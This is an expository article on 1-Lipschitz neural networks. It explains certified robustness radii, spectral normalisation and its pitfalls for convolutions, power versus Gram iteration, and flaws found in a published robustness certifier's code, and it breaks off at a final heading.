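# 1-Lipschitz neural networks: spectral normalisation, orthogonal layers and certified robustness

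## What is a 1-Lipschitz network, and how does it certify a prediction?

In a 1-Lipschitz neural network, shifting the input by some distance shifts the vector of output scores by at most the same distance. Researchers use this property mainly to prove that a classifier is stable. A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Because the scores can change only so fast, a class with a clear lead at one input must stay ahead for some distance around it, and one run of the network is enough to calculate that distance. Researchers build these networks from layers that are each 1-Lipschitz, and the hard part is doing so without severely limiting what the network can learn.

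### Attacks and proofs

The subject grew out of the discovery that tiny changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that trained networks classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest pixel change that would produce a wrong label. They found such a change for every sample they tried, usually one too faint to see, and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Random noise is much less effective. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while crafted perturbations about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, accordingly defined the perturbations as small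 but intentionally worst-case.

Attacking a network during training often makes it more resistant, but a failed attack is evidence only about that attack, and someone may find a better one. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that many defences in papers accepted at one 2018 conference were found to be inadequate soon after the acceptances were announced. A certificate for a given input consists of a radius and a proof that no perturbation smaller than that radius, whether or not anyone has thought of it, changes the prediction.

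One way to obtain such a proof is to write the network and the allowed perturbations as a system of constraints and give it to a solver, which either proves the prediction safe or returns a counterexample. For networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the exact version of this problem is NP-complete (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). Current verifiers therefore mostly solve an easier, relaxed problem and sometimes return "unknown".

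Randomised smoothing is another way to certify a prediction. It runs any classifier on many noisy copies of the input and predicts by majority vote, and the certified radius grows with the size of the majority. Each prediction takes many runs, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

A Lipschitz certificate needs one run and holds with certainty, provided that somebody has already established how fast the network's output can change.

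### Lipschitz constants and singular values

Write ‖x‖ for the ordinary Euclidean length of a vector, also called its ℓ2 norm. A function f is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this is true. A Lipschitz bound is any proven upper limit on that constant, and it may lie far above it. "1-Lipschitz" means that the constant is at most 1; a function that shrinks everything by half qualifies.

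A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a fixed vector. The fixed vector cancels when we subtract one output from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on the matrix. The matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid (possibly a flattened one), and the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are the matrix's singular values. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the most the matrix stretches any direction, so it is exactly the layer's Lipschitz constant.

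Let M be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which sends the point (a, b) to (a + b, b). The squares of its singular values are the eigenvalues of MᵀM, which has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). These eigenvalues solve t² − 3t + 1 = 0, so the singular values are about 1.618 and 0.618. M stretches the direction (0.53, 0.85) the most, by a factor of 1.618, and shrinks the perpendicular direction to 0.618 of its length. M preserves area, since its singular values multiply to 1, but as a layer it is not 1-Lipschitz because its norm, the larger singular value, exceeds 1. The norm of a matrix this small can be found by hand. For large matrices, the usual method is power iteration, which approaches the norm from below by repeated multiplication.

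A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ is the identity matrix, or equivalently if all its singular values equal 1. Orthogonal matrices, such as rotations and reflections, preserve the length of every vector. Layers often have different numbers of inputs and outputs, and these can use a semi-orthogonal matrix W, for which either WᵀW or WWᵀ is the identity. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that both kinds of semi-orthogonal matrix have Lipschitz constant 1. If the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs and WᵀW is the identity, it preserves all lengths. If it has fewer outputs than inputs, it must send some directions to zero. For example, the one-row matrix (1, 0) has constant 1 but erases any difference in the second coordinate.

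The activation functions between the linear layers also have Lipschitz constants. ReLU never pushes two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1, and the same is true of several other common activations. But Luo and colleagues put the constant of GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, at about 1.13.

### What happens when layers are stacked

If f has constant L₁ and g has constant L₂, then feeding the output of f into g gives a function with constant at most L₁·L₂. The first layer stretches a distance by at most L₁, and the second stretches the result by at most L₂. For a plain chain of linear layers and 1-Lipschitz activations, the product of the spectral norms is therefore a valid Lipschitz bound for the whole network. (Attention layers, which have no finite constant over all inputs, do not fit this scheme.)

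A residual block adds its input x to the output of an inner branch φ, giving x + φ(x). By the triangle inequality, the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of φ. If φ is 1-Lipschitz, the bound for one block is 2, and the bound for ten such blocks in a row is 2¹⁰ = 1024. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, note that this is a reason to take a weighted average of x and φ(x) instead of their sum. For example, ½x + ½φ(x) is 1-Lipschitz whenever φ is.

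The product bound is safe but usually loose. For M followed by its inverse, which also has norm 1.618, the bound is 2.618, but the combined map is the identity, which has constant 1. For M applied ten times, the bound is 1.618¹⁰, about 123, but the product has rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) and a norm of only about 10.1. The bound is reached only if each layer receives its input difference in the direction it stretches most. In both examples, the difference that M stretches most leaves it in a direction that the next layer stretches less.

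Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated how much the product can overestimate the Lipschitz constant of a network with activations. The product is exact only if every activation maps the most-stretched output direction of one layer onto the most sensitive input direction of the next. An activation acts on each coordinate separately, so it can do little to change a vector's direction. If the two directions are random, the best alignment it can achieve tends to 1/π as the dimension grows. If each layer's largest singular value is also much larger than its second, the product is too large by a factor of about π per activation, or roughly 100 for a network with five linear layers. They present this as the most that a better analysis of this sort could improve the estimate, since real layers are neither random nor dominated by a single direction.

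The product bound is also large for real networks. Szegedy and colleagues computed a bound for each of the eight layers with weights in AlexNet, an image classifier. The values range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000. They note that a small bound proves that adversarial examples do not exist, but a large one does not prove that they do. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared their bound for a small convolutional network with the steepest slope they could find by search, and the bound was 39.9 times larger. (The steepest slope found may be below the true constant, so the real gap could be smaller.) The same ratio was 1.42 for a network they had trained to keep its bound low relative to its margins. How loose the product bound is therefore depends a great deal on the network's weights.

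Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), even approximating the constant within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks. These are worst-case results, and the constant can be easier to estimate for particular networks. The method in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which uses a form of convex optimisation called semidefinite programming, gave bounds that almost coincided with the true constant on networks trained to read handwritten digits. But a sharper estimate doesn't change the network, whose decision boundary may still be very close to the data. Designing every layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 fixes the bound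 before training begins, so training can focus on increasing the margins.

### From margin to radius

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, let L be a Lipschitz bound for F, and let the margin be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Suppose that a perturbation δ lowers the correct class's score by a and raises some rival's score by b. A crude argument says that neither score can move by more than L·‖δ‖, so that the gap between them closes by at most 2L·‖δ‖. This is true but wasteful. Both changes are coordinates of one displacement of the output vector, and the whole displacement has length at most L·‖δ‖, so that

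a² + b² ≤ L² · ‖δ‖².

Under that constraint the sum a + b is largest when a and b are equal, and then it is √2·L·‖δ‖. The difference of two scores is therefore a √2·L-Lipschitz function of the input. The correct class stays ahead of this rival as long as √2·L·‖δ‖ is smaller than its lead, and since the margin is the smallest of all the leads, the argument covers every rival at once. This gives the certificate of Tsuzuku and colleagues:

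certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 0.7 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.7/1.414 = 0.495, so no perturbation shorter than that can change the prediction. If the network instead has ten layers, each of norm 2, the product bound gives L = 1024 and the radius falls to about 0.0005. The prediction may be just as stable as before, but a certificate with so small a radius is nearly useless.

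Dividing the scores by 1024 makes the network 1-Lipschitz but leaves the certified radius unchanged, because it also divides the margin by 1024. The radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz bound, so a 1-Lipschitz network not trained for large margins gives correct but tiny certificates.

The formula sometimes gives the exact distance to the decision boundary and sometimes underestimates it. Suppose a classifier uses its two inputs directly as its two scores. At the point (0.7, 0) the margin is 0.7, and the distance to the line where the scores tie is 0.495, which matches the formula. If M is the classifier instead, the scores at (a, b) are a + b and b. They tie where a = 0, so a point with a = 0.7 is 0.7 from the boundary. The formula certifies only 0.7/(1.414 × 1.618), or 0.306, which is less than half that distance. Tsuzuku and colleagues offer a second formula that reduces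 this gap. It treats the last linear layer separately and replaces √2·L with the bound for everything before that layer, times the length of the difference between the two classes' weight rows. For M that difference is (1, 0), which has length 1, so the second formula gives the exact distance.

### Stable does not mean correct

The proof does not assume that the predicted class is correct. The correct class is unknown at deployment, so one computes the lead of the highest-scoring class, and the certificate shows that the network predicts that class throughout the ball. If the network classifies a dog as a cat by a large lead, it also classifies every image in the ball as a cat. Brau and colleagues note that guaranteeing correctness would require knowing the correct class at prediction time, which no current method does.

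Researchers therefore judge these networks by certified robust accuracy, the share of labelled test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a stated size. If a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, and 60 of those 80 have a certified radius of 0.25 or more, its certified robust accuracy at radius 0.25 is 60%. The figure is meaningful only alongside its radius, because it equals ordinary accuracy at radius zero and falls or stays the same as the radius grows. It is a lower bound on the share of images that are both correctly classified and stable at that radius, since some of the other 20 correct images may well be stable at 0.25 even though the certificate is too loose to prove it.

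### Three things that "Lipschitz constant 1" can mean

In papers on this subject, the statement that a layer or network "has Lipschitz constant 1" can mean three different things.

"1-Lipschitz" may describe a single layer whose spectral norm is exactly 1. For example, if a matrix M has singular values 1.618 and 0.618, dividing it by 1.618 gives a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.382, which preserves length in one direction and shrinks it in the other. A 2×2 orthogonal matrix also has spectral norm 1, but both of its singular values are 1, so the norm alone does not distinguish the two matrices.

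Calling a network "1-Lipschitz" may mean that its proven Lipschitz bound, the product of the layer constants, is 1. The certificate requires only this bound, and the proof would also work if the layers had norms below 1.

Or it may be a claim about the network's true constant, namely that some pairs of inputs end up as far apart as they began, or as close to that as one likes. This does not follow from the other two claims. In a stack of ten copies of M/1.618, every layer has norm 1 and the bound is 1, but the true constant is 10.1/123, about 0.08. Orthogonal weights do not guarantee a true constant of 1 either when there are activations between them. Applying ReLU, flipping all the signs and applying ReLU again gives zero for every input, so the constant is 0, even though the sign flip is orthogonal and ReLU has constant 1. This claim also does not imply the other two, since M followed by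 its inverse has a true constant of 1 but a product bound of 2.618.

The certificate remains valid when a network's true Lipschitz constant is below the bound of 1, but the certified radius is smaller than it could be. A network whose true constant is 0.08 can separate its scores by only a small fraction of what the bound would permit, and the formula still divides these small margins by √2 as though the constant were 1.

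### Convolutions as matrices

Image classifiers consist largely of convolutional layers. A convolution slides a small window of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes each output pixel from the pixels under the window, using the same weights at every position. An image inside a network usually has many channels, meaning several numbers per pixel, and the kernel mixes these as well. The operation is linear, so if we write all the pixel values as one long vector, the convolution multiplies that vector by a very large matrix. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of this matrix, not of the kernel. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels with 64 channels, the vector has 65,536 entries and the matrix has more than four billion.

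The structure of the matrix makes the problem manageable if the convolution is circular, meaning that a window running off one edge of the image continues from the opposite edge. A circular convolution is a weighted sum of shifted copies of the image. Shifting a pure wave around a closed loop only changes its phase, which multiplies the wave by a complex number of size 1. With a single channel, the convolution therefore multiplies each wave by a number that depends on its frequency, without mixing frequencies. With many channels, the wave's strengths in the input channels form a short vector, and the convolution multiplies this vector by a small channel-by-channel matrix specific to that frequency.

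The discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of such waves, preserves lengths when suitably scaled, so it leaves singular values unchanged. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) proved in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* that the singular values of the whole convolution are therefore those of all the small matrices taken together. The layer's norm is the largest norm of any small matrix, and the layer is orthogonal exactly when every small matrix preserves lengths. In the example above, 1,024 matrices of side 64, one per frequency, replace one matrix of side 65,536. For n by n pixels and m channels, decomposing the large matrix directly takes time proportional to n⁶m³, while the Fourier route takes on the order of n²m²(m + log n).

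M also appears in a simple convolution example. Suppose a convolution copies two channels and adds the second channel's value at the pixel to the right to the first channel. At frequency zero, where the image is constant, the neighbour equals the pixel itself, so the small matrix is M. At other frequencies, the upper-right 1 becomes a complex number of absolute value 1, which does not change the singular values. They are 1.618 and 0.618 at every frequency, so the layer's norm is 1.618.

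Many practical networks pad the border of the image with zeros instead of wrapping around. The large matrix is then doubly-block Toeplitz, and the separation into frequencies is no longer exact, as *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) notes. Sedghi and colleagues treat the circular case as an approximation to the padded one. That is reasonable for studying or regularising a layer, but a certificate needs a proven upper bound for the convolution the network actually computes.

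## How does spectral normalisation bound a layer, and when does the bound fail?

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value, so that the layer stretches no direction by much more than a factor of 1. It adds little computation to training and works with most architectures. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to stabilise the training of image generators, where a bound that is wrong by a constant factor does little harm. A robustness certificate, however, is valid only if the bound is a true upper bound. Common implementations fail to guarantee this because they compute the norm of the wrong matrix for convolutions, stop estimating the norm too early, or ignore rounding error.

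### Why image generators needed a Lipschitz limit

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into images, and the discriminator outputs the probability that an image is real. The generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which gives the change to a generated image that would raise this probability fastest.

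Let q(x) and p(x) be the probability densities of real and generated images. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs q(x)/(q(x) + p(x)). This equals the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, of

f(x) = log q(x) − log p(x).

Nothing limits the slope of f. Suppose that each "image" is a single number, and that real and generated images are normally distributed around 1 and 0, each with standard deviation 0.1. Then f is a straight line with slope 100. The best discriminator rises from almost 0 to almost 1 near the midpoint, but its slope at 0, where the generated images are centred, is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. If f instead has slope 1 and the same midpoint, the discriminator's slope at 0 is 0.235, which is large enough for the generator to learn from. Miyato and colleagues note that when real and generated images do not overlap, a perfect discriminator exists,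 its gradient is zero, and the generator stops learning.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, limited the slope by weight clipping, which forces every weight to lie between −c and c. This bounds the network, because an m by n matrix with such entries has norm at most c√(mn). But a matrix reaches that limit only if all its rows are equal up to sign. With c = 1, the 2×2 matrix of ones has singular values 2 and 0, while M, which also satisfies the constraint, has 1.618 and 0.618. A more sensitive discriminator separates real from generated images better, so training with clipping favours matrices that respond to very few features.

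Weight normalisation, which rescales each row of the matrix to length 1, has the same drawback. It fixes the sum of the squared singular values at the number of rows, so one singular value can grow only if others shrink. After weight normalisation, M has singular values 1.307 and 0.541, so it is still not 1-Lipschitz. Miyato and colleagues found that in discriminators trained with either clipping or weight normalisation, the singular values of the first five layers were concentrated in a few components.

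*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani et al., 2017) constrains the function instead of the weights. Its gradient penalty picks random points on the lines between real and generated images and penalises the discriminator if the length of its gradient at those points differs from 1. This does not favour low-rank matrices, but it acts only at the sampled points, which move as the generator changes, and it needs an extra forward and backward pass. The penalty cannot certify robustness, because a small gradient at some points does not guarantee a small gradient between them.

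### Dividing by the largest singular value

Spectral normalisation replaces the weight matrix W with W/σ(W), where σ(W) is the spectral norm of W. The normalised matrix has spectral norm exactly 1, so by the product rule, a chain of such layers with 1-Lipschitz activations is 1-Lipschitz.

Dividing M by its spectral norm gives the matrix from the previous section, with rows (0.618, 0.618) and (0, 0.618) and singular values 1 and 0.382. The ratio of the singular values stays at 2.618, so the layer still scales one main direction 2.618 times as much as the other. Small singular values weaken the gradient in deep networks, which is the main argument for orthogonal layers. Dividing does not push the matrix towards low rank, because the norm depends only on the largest singular value and the others can take any value up to it.

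Calculating all the singular values at every training step would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues use power iteration. They keep a vector u for each layer, which starts out random, and repeat two steps:

v ← Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖, then u ← Wv / ‖Wv‖.

The estimate of the norm is uᵀWv, which equals ‖Wv‖. Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. For M and the starting vector u = (1, 0), the first round gives v = (0.707, 0.707) and an estimate of 1.581. The second round gives 1.6172 and the third gives 1.61802, while the true norm is 1.61803.

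Each training update changes W only slightly, so the u from one update is a good starting point for the next. Miyato and colleagues therefore keep u and run a single round per update. Training took about 10 to 20% longer than with weight normalisation on small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and almost the same time as with no normalisation on the larger images of STL-10.

### The penalty hidden in the gradient

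Training adjusts W, but the network uses W/σ(W), so the gradient has to pass through the division. Let h be the layer's input and let δ be the gradient of the training objective V with respect to the layer's output. Without normalisation, the gradient for the weights would be the average of δhᵀ over the batch. The derivative of σ(W) with respect to W is u₁v₁ᵀ, where u₁ and v₁ are the output and input directions of the largest singular value. The quotient rule then gives

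∂V/∂W = (1/σ(W)) · (average of δhᵀ − λ u₁v₁ᵀ), with λ = average of δᵀ(W/σ(W))h.

The extra term penalises the top singular direction with a strength λ that depends on the data. λ is positive when δ and the layer's output point in similar directions, that is, when making the output larger would improve the objective.

If h lies along v₁ and δ along u₁, fitting the data would require more stretching in the direction that M already stretches most. Then λ = 1, the two terms cancel, and the weights do not change. If h and δ lie along the other pair of singular directions, then λ = 0.382, and a step of size η raises the smaller singular value of M by 0.618η and lowers the larger by 0.236η, bringing the two closer together. In both cases the gradient is perpendicular to W, because scaling W up or down does not change W/σ(W).

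In 2017, Yoshida and Miyato proposed adding the spectral norm to the training loss as a penalty. This penalty has the same strength whatever the data are, and does not fix the norm at a set value.

### Results on image generation

Miyato and colleagues compared the methods by two standard scores for generated images. The inception score is higher when an image classifier assigns each image to a class with high confidence and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of a classifier's internal features on real and generated images, and lower is better. Their orthonormal penalty, taken from earlier work on GANs, adds the squared entries of WᵀW − I to the loss, which pushes all singular values towards 1.

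| Constraint on the discriminator | CIFAR-10 inception | CIFAR-10 FID | STL-10 inception | STL-10 FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 6.41 | 42.6 | 7.57 | 64.2 |
| Gradient penalty (Wasserstein GAN) | 6.68 | 40.2 | 8.42 | 55.1 |
| Weight normalisation | 6.84 | 34.7 | 7.16 | 73.4 |
| Orthonormal penalty | 7.40 | 29.0 | 8.56 | 46.7 |
| Spectral normalisation | 7.42 | 29.3 | 8.28 | 53.1 |
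| Orthonormal penalty, residual network | 7.92 | 23.8 | 8.72 | 42.4 |
| Spectral normalisation, residual network | 8.22 | 21.7 | 9.10 | 40.1 |

Spectral normalisation clearly beat clipping and weight normalisation, but its advantage over the orthonormal penalty is less clear. With the plain convolutional network, the two were level on CIFAR-10 and the orthonormal penalty was ahead on STL-10. After Miyato and colleagues doubled the number of updates, spectral normalisation had a marginally higher inception score on STL-10 (8.69 against 8.67) but still a worse FID. When they widened the last layers, the orthonormal penalty produced worse images and spectral normalisation did not. They suggest that forcing all singular values to 1 makes the discriminator use features it would do better to ignore.

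Spectral normalisation also tolerated a wider range of training settings. Across six combinations of learning rate, momentum and update schedule, it kept working at the high learning rates where the gradient penalty failed. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and images of 128 by 128 pixels, training collapsed at the start without normalisation and with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations. With the orthonormal penalty, results stopped improving after about 20,000 iterations, while with spectral normalisation they kept improving and reached an inception score of 21.1.

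None of these experiments tests a robustness certificate. A GAN discriminator needs its slope to stay moderate during training. If the images are good, it matters little whether its Lipschitz constant is 1 or 50.

### The reshaped kernel is not the convolution

The weights of a convolutional layer form a kernel with four dimensions: output channels, input channels, height and width. Miyato and colleagues flatten the last three into one to get a matrix K with one row per output channel, then divide the kernel by the norm of K. They used this method in the original experiments, although Brau and colleagues describe it as dividing by the norm of the convolution itself. Miyato and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the layer's norm depends on stride and padding, but say that it differs only by a fixed constant.

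Normalising the flattened kernel can leave a convolution with a Lipschitz constant well above 1. Suppose a layer has one channel and a 3×3 kernel with every entry equal to 1/3. Flattened, the kernel is a single row of nine entries with length √(9 × 1/9) = 1, so spectral normalisation doesn't change it. If every pixel of the input image is 1, the convolution adds nine pixels and divides by 3, so every output pixel is 3. The layer triples this image, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 3. Ten such layers multiply a constant image by 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

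The general factor follows from counting how often the window covers each pixel. At every output position, the convolution multiplies K by a patch, the vector of input values under the window. The squared length of the output is the sum over all positions of ‖K · patch‖², which is at most σ(K)² times the sum of the squared patch lengths. If the window is k by k and moves one pixel at a time, each input pixel belongs to at most k² patches, so the squared patch lengths add up to at most k² times the squared length of the image. Therefore

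norm of the convolution ≤ k · σ(K).

The example with entries of 1/3 reaches this limit, so no smaller factor works for every kernel. If the window moves in steps of s pixels, each pixel belongs to fewer patches, and the factor falls to k/s, rounded up. The plain discriminator of Miyato and colleagues has four 3×3 layers with a step of 1 and three 4×4 layers with a step of 2. Its proven Lipschitz bound is therefore 3⁴ × 2³ = 648 instead of 1, although its true constant may be far lower.

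Most kernels do not reach the limit. For example, the two-channel convolution from the previous section acts as M at frequency zero and has norm 1.618. At each pixel, its first output channel is the sum of the first input channel's value there and the second input channel's value one pixel to the right. Its second output channel copies the second input channel. The two weights on the second input channel occupy different columns of the flattened kernel, so the kernel's rows, of lengths √2 and 1, are perpendicular and σ(K) is only 1.414. Dividing the kernel by 1.414 leaves the convolution with norm 1.144, which is 14% above 1. If the right-hand neighbour's weight moves to the centre pixel, so that the kernel is 1×1, the flattened kernel is M itself and the two norms are equal.

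Dividing by k · σ(K) would be safe, but it would usually shrink the layer far too much. The two-channel example, stored as a 3×3 kernel, would have norm 0.381. It is better to estimate the norm of the convolution itself, as Gouk and colleagues did in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018). Power iteration can do this without writing out the convolution's full matrix, because applying the convolution multiplies by that matrix and applying the matching transposed convolution multiplies by its transpose. The vector v then has the shape of an image instead of a patch.

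The Fourier method of Sedghi, Gupta and Long gives the exact norm when the convolution wraps around the edges. For the kernel with entries of 1/3, the gain is 3 at frequency zero and smaller at all other frequencies, so the correct divisor is 3. Brau and colleagues note that such exact calculations usually increase the computation needed for training.

For zero padding, the circular norm still gives a proven bound when computed on a slightly larger image. If we place a 32×32 image in the corner of a 33×33 image that is otherwise zero, apply the circular 3×3 convolution, and crop the result to 32×32, we get exactly the zero-padded convolution, because the extra row and column of zeros stop opposite edges from mixing. Adding zeros preserves the image's length as a vector and cropping never increases it, so the padded layer's norm is at most the circular norm on the larger image. In the example,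 the padded norm is 2.98 and the bound is 3.

### Why the looser version trains better

*Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2020) compared GANs trained on CIFAR-10 using the flattened-kernel version of spectral normalisation with GANs trained using the strict version, which computes the correct norm. With the strict version, the discriminator's gradients vanished during training and the generated images scored worse.

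Lin and colleagues' explanation is that spectral normalisation limits the typical size of a weight. The squared entries of an m by n matrix A add up to the sum of its squared singular values, which is at most min(m, n) · σ(A)². The average squared entry of A/σ(A) is therefore at most min(m, n)/(mn), which is 1/max(m, n). For the flattened kernel of a typical hidden layer, the larger dimension is the number of inputs that feed each output value. LeCun initialisation, a much older rule for choosing starting weights, sets their variance to 1 divided by this number so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. Spectral normalisation of the flattened kernel thus resembles LeCun initialisation, and Lin and colleagues observed that the variance stayed within their limit throughout training.

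The strict version divides by a larger number, so each layer's output is smaller, and the signal and its gradient shrink over many layers. Lin and colleagues tested this by multiplying every strictly normalised weight by a fixed factor. With a factor of 1.75, the strict version had about the same image scores, gradients and weight variances as the loose one, which is good evidence that the two differ mostly in scale. They also say that controlling gradients is unlikely to be the only reason spectral normalisation works.

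The factor of 1.75 also removes the 1-Lipschitz guarantee, since over seven layers it raises the Lipschitz bound to about 50. The loose version limits gradient growth only to within a similar constant, which is enough for a GAN. A certified classifier gains nothing from such a factor, because rescaling a network does not change its certified radius. It needs strict normalisation, or at least a bound that correctly includes the factors, and a training method that works with the weaker signals.

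Lin and colleagues then averaged the norms of two flattenings, one by output channel and one by input channel, and tuned the scale. This lowered the FID from 31.4 to 26.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 75.1 to 69.0 on ImageNet. Without a tuned scale, the averaged version failed almost completely on ImageNet, with an FID of 265, which again suggests that performance depends heavily on the scale.

### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

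Even for the right matrix, power iteration measures how much W stretches one particular vector, so the estimate never exceeds the norm and is usually somewhat below it. Dividing W by an underestimate leaves the layer with a norm slightly above 1. In the GAN discriminators of Miyato and colleagues, the norms of the normalised matrices mostly stayed between 1 and 1.05, but two layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training. If each of ten layers has norm 1.05, the network's Lipschitz constant can be as high as 1.63, and the true safe radius can be correspondingly smaller than the certified one.

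A linear classifier shows how this produces a false certificate. Let W have rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), whose singular values are 3 and 1. At the input (1, 0) the scores are 2 and −1, so the margin is 3 and the certified radius is 3/(1.414 × 3) = 0.707. This is exactly the distance to the line where the two scores tie. Now estimate the norm by power iteration with v = (1, 0) as the first trial vector:

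- The first estimate is ‖(2, −1)‖ = 2.236, which gives a radius of 0.949.
- The second estimate is 2.984, which gives 0.711.
- The third estimate is 2.9998, which gives a radius only 0.007% too large.

The first radius is far too large. The point (0.4, 0.6) is 0.849 from the input, within the supposedly safe radius, but its scores are 0.2 and 0.8, so the classifier predicts the other class. Each round shrinks the unwanted part of v, relative to the wanted part, by the squared ratio of the two singular values. This factor is 1/9 here, so convergence is fast, but it is much slower when several singular values are close to the largest. If v starts along (1, 1), the direction with singular value 1, the estimate stays at 1 and the radius at 2.12. A random start avoids this with probability 1, but a start that is very likely to be good and a number of rounds that looks sufficient are not enough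 for a proof.

Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues developed for convolutional layers in 2023, approaches the norm from above. It works on the matrix instead of a trial vector. Start with W₀ = W and repeat

Wᵢ₊₁ = WᵢᵀWᵢ.

After n rounds, the method takes the Frobenius norm of Wₙ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and then takes the square root n more times.

The result is an upper bound at every stage. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of all the squared singular values, so it cannot be smaller than the square of the largest one. Each multiplication WᵢᵀWᵢ squares every singular value, and the later square roots undo this. The bound tightens because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum. For M, with its true norm of 1.61803, the two methods close in from opposite sides:

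| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5811 | 1.6266 |
| 2 | 1.6172 | 1.6181 |
| 3 | 1.61802 | 1.61803 (rounded) |

For the false certificate above, one round of Gram iteration gives a norm of 3.009 and a radius of 0.705, slightly less than the true distance of 0.707. With Gram iteration, stopping early makes the certified radius smaller, but the certificate remains valid.

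The bound's maximum error is also known in advance. If r singular values are non-zero, the bound after n rounds is too high by a factor of at most r raised to the power 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. For a matrix with 128 rows, this factor is at most 11.3 before the first round and about 1.001 after eleven rounds. Each round takes more computation than a round of power iteration, because it multiplies whole matrices rather than a matrix by a vector. It therefore makes sense to use power iteration during training, where thousands of updates need only a rough estimate, and Gram iteration once at the end, for the certificate.

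### Flaws in a certifier's code

A certificate also depends on the program that calculates it. GloRo, a method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), trains a network and certifies its outputs with Lipschitz bounds. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in GloRo's reference code that an attacker could use.

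The most damaging flaw was a programming error in power iteration that would give wrong results even in exact arithmetic. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length of each vector before normalising it. This is harmless for ordinary weights, but if a layer's weights are tiny, the added number is larger than the length itself, so the vector shrinks every round and the norm estimate comes out too low. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary, non-robust network to read the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. These changes cancel in exact arithmetic, so the scores and the true Lipschitz bound stay the same. The GloRo code, however, reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, about five times the radius of 0.3 that is usual for this dataset. Tobler and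 colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images that the code had certified. Someone could publish such a network online and claim the false accuracy.

The code also mishandled ties. When it compared the winning class with the other classes, it excluded every class with the same score as the winner, not just the winner itself. If all scores were equal, no classes remained to compare, and the code certified the output at any radius, even though an input with tied scores lies on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for networks trained on three datasets.

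Only the remaining flaw came from floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers to a limited precision. For weights near 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest size the format can normally hold, the code calculated a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero and so certified every output at every radius.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that a program meets its specification. Their specification defines robustness: if the program certifies an output, then for every input that produces that output, no input within the given distance has a different predicted class. The program uses exact fractions, which repeated multiplication would make enormous, so it truncates them to 16 decimal places after each round of Gram iteration and adds a proven bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots by an averaging method whose result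 is never below the true root. The proof takes a few standard facts about matrices as axioms.

On honestly trained networks, the verified program certified almost as many predictions as the unverified GloRo code. For an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, it certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, against 95.76% for the GloRo code, and calculating the bounds took 17 minutes. Attacks showed that the true share of stable predictions was at most 1.72 percentage points higher. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, calculating the bounds took 19 hours, and the certified robust accuracy at radius 0.141 was 35.95%, 0.22 points below the unverified figure. Once the bounds have been calculated, each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, so it does not yet cover the convolutional networks that reach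 the highest certified accuracy.

### Rounding in the network itself

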